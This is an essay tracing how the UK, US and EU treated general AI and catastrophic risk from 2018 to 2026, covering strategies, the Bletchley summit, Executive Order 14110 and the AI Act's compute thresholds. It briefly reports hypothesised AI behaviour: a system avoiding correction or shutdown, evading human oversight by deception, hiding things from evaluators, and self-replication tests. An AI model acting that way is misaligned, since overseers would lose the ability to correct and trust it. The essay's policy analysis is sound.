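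The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) soon accused the Lords of missing "the existential risk in the room". It cited a survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. They expected AI to translate languages better than people by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and write a bestselling book by 2049. The paper also cited Lord Kelvin, who ruled out heavier-than-air flight eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and Lord Rutherford, who in 1933 called atomic power "moonshine". These stories prove little, since anyone can collect sceptics who were wrong and leave out those who were right. The survey was better evidence. Its forecasts for essays and translation must have looked bold beside "little to no progress", but the essay forecast was too slow, as ChatGPT was writing passable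 essays by the end of 2022.

According to The Entrepreneurs Network, Bostrom did not go into the risks when he gave oral evidence. His institute's written evidence discussed them and offered the Lords help with policy. Martin Rees, an astronomer and member of the Lords who co-founded CSER, was just as restrained when the House debated the report that November. Rees (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, called it "timely and balanced" and spent most of his speech on jobs, data and care for the old. But he also said it would be rash to predict how transformative AI might be in 20 years, and noted that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had reached its goal years before its makers expected.

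Rees thought one obstacle might never be overcome and could keep machines from becoming truly intelligent. They learned from millions of examples, but to learn how people behave they would have to watch real homes and workplaces, where events happen far too slowly to supply that many. If machines did overcome this obstacle, their much faster thinking could give them advantages over people. Language models have since overcome much of it by learning from the enormous written record of what people do and say. The committee was under little pressure to reconsider when even Rees, who co-founded a centre for existential risk, left the question this open in his speech.

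### What the government answered

The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), published in June, runs to some forty pages and contains nothing on general AI, superintelligence or existential risk.

The committee defined its subject narrowly in two or three paragraphs at the start, and its 74 recommendations kept to that definition. None of them concerned general AI, so officials did not have to address it when they answered the recommendations. Nobody had decided that general AI was not the government's business, and the response is not evidence that ministers had considered it and rejected it.

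The groups that worried about extinction had more success drawing attention to nearer dangers. In February 2018 experts from CSER, Bostrom's institute, OpenAI and other organisations published a report on the malicious use of AI, which covered mass-produced fraud and cyberattacks. The Lords cited it and recommended that researchers who apply for public money explain how others might misuse their work. The government's research funding body agreed with the aim but planned to rely on its existing ethics reviews.

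The committee and the Ministry of Defence disagreed over loss of control. The ministry called a weapon autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". A weapon could choose and attack targets by itself and still fall far short of that standard. The committee found the definition out of step with other governments' and asked for a new one within eight months. The ministry replied that it had no plans to change its definition.

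The committee had also asked the government to convene a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. In its reply, the government listed its new institutions and an AI investment package of up to £0.95 billion, but did not address the proposed summit.

### The expert group in Brussels

A European group argued openly about general AI, which the British committee had set aside in a definition. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. One was Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and had founded CSER with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price.

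The experts published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, with a short passage on potential longer-term concerns. A footnote listed general AI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as examples that some people had in mind, and added that many others thought them unrealistic. The passage argued for regular assessment of these subjects as a precaution, since the effects could be very large and the future was uncertain. The experts said they had not been able to agree on this part and asked for comments.

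The precautionary argument is stronger than it may look because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A sceptic who gives general AI a one per cent chance of arriving within 20 years could still accept a regular assessment, which costs a few salaries. The same sceptic might fairly object to official guidelines that list superintelligence alongside mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Readers may think that all of them are equally speculative, and governments may find it easier to neglect the dangers that already exist.

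The final guidelines, published in April 2019, centre on seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and accountability. None is specific to general AI, though oversight and robustness would matter for it too. The guidelines were not binding. When the Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, it classified systems mainly by their intended use, which left little room for dangers arising from a system's generality.

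### Britain names the risk

Five months later, the British government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021), which took a different view of the subject. Much of it resembles the strategies of the first wave. Ministers promised to make Britain "a global AI superpower" with the most "pro-innovation" regulation in the world, and wrote at length about skills, data, investment and the health service. But the strategy also has a passage near the beginning headed "The longer term" and another near the end on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development".

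The earlier passage opens with the usual caution that the promises of AI have remained "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. The Villani mission had moved on from strong AI because it was distant, but the British strategy said that, although general AI might seem like science fiction, concern about AI whose aims do not fit human interests was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government would focus first on existing systems, but it took the "firm stance" that Britain must watch the technology, take the possibility of general AI seriously and steer development in a peaceful, human-aligned direction.

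In the later passage the government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It then assigned work, which moves the strategy from acknowledgement to action:

- Action 9 in the strategy's third part is to coordinate processes across government "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". The job went to the Office for AI, the small unit responsible for AI policy, and was to include a review of the government's own technical expertise.
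- Action 10 commits the government to joint work with researchers and the defence and security services, so as "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

The government also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly, and to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

The strategy worded these commitments modestly. The Office for AI was to *assess* and *coordinate*, and even the action on catastrophe was to *understand how to* prevent one. The strategy's summary table describes that action as learning what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", which adds the goal of advancing AI. The section with these actions includes no budget, staff or new power over companies. It mentions only powers that ministers already had, under the National Security and Investment Act, to deal with "a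 small number of potentially concerning actors". The White House had also asked a named body in 2016 to watch for milestones on the way to general AI.

The British government reasoned differently from the American officials, who had thought general AI very unlikely within 20 years and so allowed it little effect on policy. The British government gave no date, and treated uncertainty about the date as a reason to keep monitoring AI's progress, much as the European experts had proposed in their draft. Such a policy doesn't rely on a correct forecast, but it can fail if nobody does the monitoring.

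Britain's strategy says AI could change the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". The phrase reflects an older misunderstanding, that the danger comes from AI waking up, which Nate Soares of MIRI had tried to correct in 2016. But the strategy also refers to *non-aligned* general AI, which places the danger in the machine's goals, as Soares had.

Britain's commitment to take general AI seriously has lasted through several governments. When a peer asked about the risks of superintelligence in December 2025, Lloyd answered for the Labour government that the possibility of general AI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Lloyd, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later, the government's speaker told the House of Lords that some experts thought general AI could arrive by 2030 (*AI Systems*, 2026), whereas the House had heard in 2018 that there was little to no progress towards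 it.

### How the passage got in

No public document shows who wrote the sentence on non-aligned general AI or who argued for it inside government. In January 2021 the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised ministers, published sixteen recommendations, the main one being a national strategy. A month later the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) stated that ministers were still considering the idea, so officials probably settled the text between late February and September 2021. The government credited the council with a central role in gathering evidence, and also used a survey that the council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

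The strategy's passage on the longer term links to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Another link leads to the AI pages of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links suggest that whoever drafted the passage had read, or been given, writing by people who feared superintelligence, and wanted to set a security agency's work beside it.

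Those people had been talking to Parliament for at least five years. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Bostrom's institute and two allied groups. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, from the APPG for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of members, describes a meeting on how to make AI safe for humans that Rees chaired in Westminster in July 2017. The speakers included Bostrom, Shahar Avin of CSER, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer in Obama's White House. According to CSER, Rees and a CSER affiliate, the former defence secretary Des Browne, later served on a Lords committee on national risk planning, and the centre's researchers gave evidence to it.

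This establishes access, but access alone does not explain the change. The same people had the same access in 2018, when the Lords called the real risks mundane and the government's reply did not mention catastrophe. By 2021, the pandemic had shown ministers how much harm neglecting an unlikely disaster could do, and AI had advanced. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that November DeepMind's AlphaFold solved a 50-year-old problem in biology, an achievement the strategy describes in a separate box. The pandemic and the advances in AI are both plausible reasons for a change of mind in Whitehall, though neither explains why an official chose to write about *alignment* in particular. The vocabulary almost certainly came from the researchers.

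### What Britain had delivered by the end of 2022

The strategy allowed six months to set up "horizon scanning functions", meaning staff who look for developments in AI safety over the medium and long term. It listed the work on catastrophic risks under "next 12 months and beyond", which sets no end date.

The government delivered much of the rest of the strategy's third part, often late. It published a standard for transparency about algorithms in November 2021 and a plan for checking AI products in December. The Ministry of Defence set out its approach to AI in June 2022, and an AI Standards Hub opened that October. The White Paper on regulation, due in early 2022, had not appeared by the end of the year. The government instead issued a shorter policy paper in July 2022, proposing that regulators concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks.

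That proposal fits poorly with the strategy. In 2022 the risk from general AI was hypothetical because no such system existed, yet ten months earlier the government had promised to take it seriously. The two positions can be reconciled if central government watches for distant dangers and leaves regulators to handle present ones. That arrangement depends on central government keeping watch, which was the part of the strategy that outsiders could least easily check. They could see whether a promised standard or hub existed, but Actions 9 and 10 promised processes inside Whitehall and no publication, so Parliament had no date on which to ask where the assessment was. The public results by December 2022 were in standards, assurance and defence.

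### The American commission

American officials wrote about more general AI in the same year, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The report, published in March 2021, has more than 700 pages, most of them about competition with China. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

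The commissioners also wrote a short passage on what would happen as AI became more general. They thought such advances could bring sudden leaps in ability, new risks, and a need for technical work to keep systems aligned with people's goals and values. They recommended that the United States monitor these advances and invest accordingly. The British government wrote something similar six months later, but the commissioners did not describe general AI as a threat in itself, and they could only advise the US government.

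The American commission was more exact than the British strategy about catastrophic risk from narrower systems. It asked the president to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from China and Russia. Anyone can check whether a president has made such a statement. Britain's promise to understand how to prevent catastrophes covered far more dangers, which made it much harder to hold anyone to it.

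### Did governments change only after 2022?

Some governments were already considering general AI or long-term AI safety before ChatGPT appeared, contrary to the popular account that ChatGPT first got their attention. The British strategy is the best evidence, since in it ministers committed to taking non-aligned general AI seriously fourteen months before ChatGPT's release. Russia had made strong AI a research aim in 2019, and American research plans had included long-term safety since 2016.

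Few governments had done much about general AI by the end of 2022. Officials had commissioned research and promised to monitor, but the strategies placed no duty concerning general AI on the companies most likely to build it. The popular account is therefore wrong about when governments first took up the idea, but much more accurate about when they began to act on it with money and institutions. The early texts may still have mattered to what followed. A British official who wanted to raise the loss of control over AI with a minister in early 2023 did not first have to argue that the subject was respectable, because government policy already addressed it.

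## 2023: Britain and the United States make catastrophic risk official policy

The UK government published its overdue White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Ministers mostly kept to the plan they had sketched the summer before. They would pass no new law at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, and would judge each use of AI in context rather than regulate the technology itself. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, pointed out that a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

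General AI comes up in a box about a new central team that was to track AI risks across the economy. The team would also monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and risks to biosecurity. The National AI Strategy of 2021 had mentioned only a long-term risk from non-aligned general AI. Ministers now called the risk "existential" but also improbable, without giving a figure or a reason. A researcher quoted by CSER still found the passage encouraging. In September Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the team existed, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Britain had therefore acted explicitly on general AI, but only by assigning officials to monitor it.

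The White Paper was more hesitant about foundation models, which are large general models trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many tasks. Officials noted that researchers disagreed about how these models worked and even about what they could do. They also thought that placing too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation. Seven months later, the government hosted a world summit on the dangers of such models.

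### A taskforce changes its name

During 2023, the emphasis of Britain's new AI taskforce shifted from building capability towards studying risk. In April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to accelerate the country's capability in the new technology. In June, after a spring of open letters about the dangers of AI, ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the taskforce's job as looking at the risks surrounding AI and carrying out safety research. On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Camrose said the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could pose significant risks to public safety and global security, though the taskforce was still meant to help the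 public sector use AI.

Hogarth argued that the taskforce was needed because a model that gets better at writing software may also get better at attacking it, and one that gets better at modelling biology may help someone make a weapon. Somebody had to test for these risks, and developers who did so alone would be "marking their own homework", as he put it in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). One of the taskforce's partners was ARC Evals, now called METR, which had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The leading companies had promised the taskforce access to their models, but the taskforce had no legal power to demand it.

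### Washington's voluntary commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency that it had negotiated with leading AI developers. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) questioned whom the new concern with advanced AI would serve. He objected that the commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". On that reading, a company could promise to test its next model thoroughly without taking on any new obligations for the chatbot it was already selling.

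The British government defined frontier AI more broadly, as any highly capable general-purpose model that could match *or* exceed the most advanced models of the day. This covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), as well as later ones.

### The British papers of October

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the British government published two papers on frontier AI. A third, on security risks up to 2025, drew partly on intelligence assessments. Officials marked both frontier papers as not government policy, which gave their writers some freedom to discuss extinction. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was less detached, saying in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the responsible thing was to address people's fears "head on".

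The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) after consulting more than 50 experts. Their estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would. Several people at leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The officials warned that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in doing so, while independent experts generally could not see inside the models.

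They then set the question aside, for a different reason from the White House's in 2016. They argued that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a person. A system might be far better than people at finding flaws in software but very bad at planning a holiday. Few would call it general AI, but it could still bring down a power grid. They concluded that a focus on general AI "may not be productive".

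On existential risk they found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose such a threat, while reporting that many experts thought it very unlikely. They described three routes:

- A self-improving system pursues its goals in ways that harm people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company pulls so far ahead that many vital systems depend on its model, which then fails.
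- People hand over more and more control to systems they do not fully understand, until they cannot take it back.

For any of these to end in extinction, the AI would need some control over systems such as weapons or finance, and people's countermeasures would have to fail.

The burden of proof had shifted considerably since the White House report of 2016. But "cannot rule out" is a weak claim. It justifies testing models and funding research on the problem, which cost little compared with the possible harm, but it would not justify closing an industry, and the officials did not suggest that it would.

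The other paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, discusses loss of control more fully. It argues that an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it had both the disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The disposition might come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the system's makers never intended. Researchers had already seen unintended goals in laboratory systems, and nobody knew how to prevent them reliably.

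The evidence that AI systems were able to take control was weaker. In one online experiment, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and afterwards they agreed with its opinion considerably more often. That is some evidence that models can influence people, but not that they can take control of anything. The AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops, and none could survive and copy itself on the internet unaided. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", which was a fair description in October 2023.

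### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines 33 terms, but general AI is not one of them. The important definition is of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without people labelling the examples, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

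The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or concealing what is happening.

The last part, about losing control, is written in terms of what a model can do. Officials applying it would need evidence that a model could deceive the people overseeing it, but they would not have to decide whether the model had goals of its own or was generally intelligent. The loose wording might also cover a model that helps a person escape oversight.

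A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. In notes on the order for CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, Paul Scharre explained that users can often strip out such safeguards with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training. Had safeguards been enough to take a model outside the definition, the most dangerous models might have escaped it on the strength of a protection that anyone with the weights could remove. (Weights are the parameters a model has learned, and whoever holds a copy can run or alter the model.)

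To bind companies directly, Biden relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce was to require any company developing such a model, or intending to, to report:

1. its current and planned training, and how it protects that training against sophisticated attackers
2. who owns and holds the weights, and how the company guards them
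3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Until the government wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and whether a model could replicate itself.

Officials used computing power to decide which companies had to report, because they needed a simple test that worked before anybody knew what a new model could do. The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). By outside estimates, every public model of the time, including GPT-4, fell below that line, so the order was aimed at the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Most such models are specialised, so the lower threshold does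 not fit well with a definition that requires a wide range of uses, though it makes sense as a precaution against pathogens.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, a cluster could carry out 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though a real training run would take longer. The government would learn who could train a very large model quickly, whether or not they had announced one. This requirement gave the Commerce Department part of the job that Bill Hibbard had proposed for the government in 2016, which was to detect every powerful AI system.

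The reporting duty in Biden's order gave officials information but no power to stop a training run, and companies did not need a licence to begin one. It still went well beyond the American documents of 2016 and 2019, which had called for research on long-term safety, because it required companies to tell the government whether their own tests had found signs of safety problems.

### Bletchley

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, more than five years after a Lords committee had asked for such a summit. About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

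Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They included both the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Russia, whose strategy had made creating strong AI a research aim, was not among them. New Zealand joined a year later.

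The governments said that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. In the best-known sentence, they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also called bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content critically important issues.

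The declaration committed its signatories to very little, and a government could sign it without changing anything at home. The signatories resolved to work together to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI, to act "as appropriate", to support an international network of safety research, and to meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration's value was as a joint statement, because an official in any of the 28 countries who wanted to raise catastrophic risk could now cite the government's own signature.

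The next day, a smaller group of governments made firmer promises. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), this group agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such work, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead an international report on the science.

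The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) shows that one roundtable was devoted entirely to loss of control. Participants at the summit put off the more demanding ideas. Some thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until proved safe, or should test models during training rather than just before release. Another proposal was an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

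### Why governments wrote about frontier AI

Politicians talked about superintelligence that year, while their governments moved away from the subject in official documents. O'Shaughnessy notes that Sunak referred to "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and that Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning".

| 2023 | Document | Name for the technology | Severe risk |
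|---|---|---|---|
| March | UK White Paper | "artificial general intelligence" | Existential risk, "high impact but low probability" |
| October | UK papers on frontier AI | "frontier AI" | An existential threat that officials could not rule out |
| October | US Executive Order 14110 | "dual-use foundation model" | "serious risk to security", including evasion of human control |
| November | Bletchley Declaration | "frontier" AI | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

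With the new vocabulary, governments no longer had to forecast when general AI would arrive. An official who expects it in 2028 and another who thinks it impossible can both support testing whether this year's best model helps a novice make a pathogen. In 2016 the White House had tied its policy to a date, so the policy depended on the accuracy of that guess. It is also hard to imagine so many governments agreeing on a sentence about general AI when the experts advising them could not agree on what the term meant.

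The defined category also gave regulators something to measure. An inspector can ask how many operations a training run will use, but can't establish that a laboratory is about to create general AI. The category also let officials investigate a possible danger without prejudging the result. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, later considered whether to restrict dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download, and found too little evidence to do so. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but its vocabulary remained in use. A 2026 order has a category of "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

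However, the British definition stops covering a model once better ones appear, even though a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2024 can still do so in 2026, when cheap copies may be everywhere. The American definition avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, but the reporting threshold had a similar weakness. The British discussion paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, well under the threshold. Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to update the reporting conditions regularly, which would have dealt with the problem if the updates had continued.

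In both the order and the declaration, governments acted on dangers that people associate with general AI but said nothing about general AI itself. In one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, a company launches a service that seems to be general AI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding things because it knows they are testing it. The officials asked how governments should respond when private companies hold so much power. Neither the order nor the declaration assigned anyone to answer that question.

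### The charge of distraction

O'Shaughnessy published the Carnegie commentary in September, before most of these documents appeared. The case was partly technical. More data and computing power had produced better models, but the trend might not last, because developers could run out of good text or investors could lose patience. AI systems also still invented facts. This doubt was reasonable in 2023, but AI has kept improving quickly, as METR's time horizons show.

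The argument about priorities does not depend on that forecast. O'Shaughnessy asked policymakers whether worry about superintelligence was diverting resources from problems such as privacy and discrimination, being used to justify costly policies, or shutting people out of the debate.

The summit's chair replied to the first criticism that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive". O'Shaughnessy had already argued that governments can do both in theory, but have limited attention, money and political capital. The two governments' actions are better evidence, and they differ. Biden's order has eight guiding principles, which include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination and lost jobs before national security. This makes it hard to argue that superintelligence had distracted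 the administration from existing harms. The British summit, by contrast, was designed to focus on frontier AI, and the government had left most existing harms to regulators without new powers.

The British officials also argued that work on present harms overlaps with work on future ones. They wrote that learning what reduces today's harms is good preparation for some future ones, and that bias in a model can be seen as an alignment problem because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The White House had made much the same claim in 2016. The overlap is limited, however. A regulator who can audit a hiring system has learned to question a developer and read test results, but not how to find out whether a model would copy itself to another computer.

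The downside that most worried O'Shaughnessy was that governments would require licences to train advanced models, and that small firms and open-source developers would struggle to get them. Neither Britain nor the United States did so in 2023. The worry about exclusion is better founded. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but were not in the group that made the agreement on testing, which consisted almost entirely of rich countries and large companies.

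### The Lords and the large firms

The most detailed British criticism came in February 2024, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, and its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, whose evidence the Lords had cited in 2018 when they found little to no progress towards general AI. Members supported the government's overall approach, but thought it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more help for British companies and universities, and quicker action on cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation. They also complained that ministers were too slow to give regulators the tools to carry out the White Paper. This lends some support to O'Shaughnessy's point about limited attention, though delays in Whitehall have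 many causes.

The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules in their own interest. Developers of closed models, for instance, might gain from strict rules on releasing weights, while developers of open models might gain from having none. The committee asked for safeguards in the technology department and the new AI Safety Institute, and for ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

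Regulatory capture was a serious possibility, because the government depended on the companies for access to their models and for much of its information about them. But some evidence points the other way. The Government Office for Science had openly warned ministers about the companies' commercial motives, and the taskforce existed so that someone other than the developers would do the testing. The American reporting threshold was also so high that it fell on the largest firms and spared small ones, a result large firms would be unlikely to lobby for. The voluntary commitments are much more consistent with capture, if they did exclude every product already on sale.

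The committee defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought such a catastrophe unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out, and was troubled that nobody had agreed on what the warning signs would be. It called existential risk exaggerated and a distraction from more immediate priorities. But the inquiry had set out to look only three years ahead, and many of the people who feared extinction from AI expected the danger later than that.

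The members were critics of the government, but they also wanted a stricter law than it did on the most dangerous models. They called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models because, they said, relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve".

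## 2021 to 2026: general AI in European law and Chinese plans

By February 2024, when the Lords committee called reliance on voluntary commitments naïve, EU negotiators had already agreed on a law that would make testing compulsory. The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general models to assess and reduce several large-scale risks, including loss of control. Lawmakers wrote these rules without deciding whether or when general AI would arrive. Chinese officials wrote about general AI more directly, but mostly in short passages, and they used a term with two quite different translations.

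### Why the first draft had no place for general models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft treated AI much as EU law treats toys and machinery, where the maker must show that a product is safe for its expected use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. Most other systems faced few or no new requirements.

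A system's category depended on its "intended purpose". Under the definitions accompanying the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, regulators were to look for that purpose in the maker's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker sells it, and can test it, for that use.

Classifying AI systems by their intended purpose works badly for a language model. Suppose a company sells access to a model that writes text, and the company's instructions mention no particular use. One customer uses the model to draft menus and another uses it to rank job applicants. The model has no single purpose to classify, and the second customer may end up with the legal duties for a high-risk system while knowing almost nothing about how the company trained the model. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European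 Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that general-purpose AI is hard to fit into any of the risk categories because it is by definition not limited to a specific purpose.

The Commission had described its choices as "future-proof", but member states were trying to fill this gap within seven months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body in which national governments negotiate laws), proposed a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reasoning that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose in the law's sense, so selling one should not in itself trigger any duties. The duties would fall on whoever put the system to a high-risk use.

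The article exempted systems such as image recognition and translation software, which are nowhere near general AI. Some people who worried about general AI still greeted it as a breakthrough. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, mistakenly announced that regulation of general AI was being considered for the first time. But the article did put the category into a legal text, and others could then attach duties to it.

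By May 2022, several governments had commented on the article and committees of the European Parliament had proposed their own versions, according to *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. On 6 December 2022, national governments agreed on a common position, summarised in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Under it, some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of them, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and written a further legal act to set out how the requirements would apply.

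OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. European governments had therefore been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year before most voters had used it, but they had decided to leave the details for later.

### From systems to models

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues write that EU legislators were surprised. Parliament, which had not yet adopted its position, responded in June with a separate set of duties for "foundation models". The Council had wanted to regulate a general-purpose system when it might serve a high-risk use, but Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying model before anyone built it into a product.

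Parliament's approach suits severe risks much better. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it can do so through any of the hundreds of products built on it, and only the company that trained it can test it thoroughly. But several governments, including France, Germany and Italy, resisted Parliament's text in the autumn, and general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations.

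The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper of 28 November, outlined the compromise. It proposed light duties, mostly about documentation, for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models "with systemic risk". A model would fall into the second group if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's order four weeks earlier, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the EU published it that July.

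The final European threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered a model already on sale, while the American one applied only to its successors.

The new terms confused even some specialists. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the draft law, says Parliament distinguished foundation models from "AGI", but the other category in the debate was general-purpose AI.

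### How the 10^25 presumption works

In the Act, systemic risks are, roughly, risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Ideally, regulators would identify those models by testing what they can do, but lawmakers accepted in *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that people might understand a model's full range of abilities better only after its release. They therefore chose an indicator that is available earlier, the amount of computation used in training.

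Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of calculations each parameter takes part in for each token during training. About two (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the parameters.

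Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

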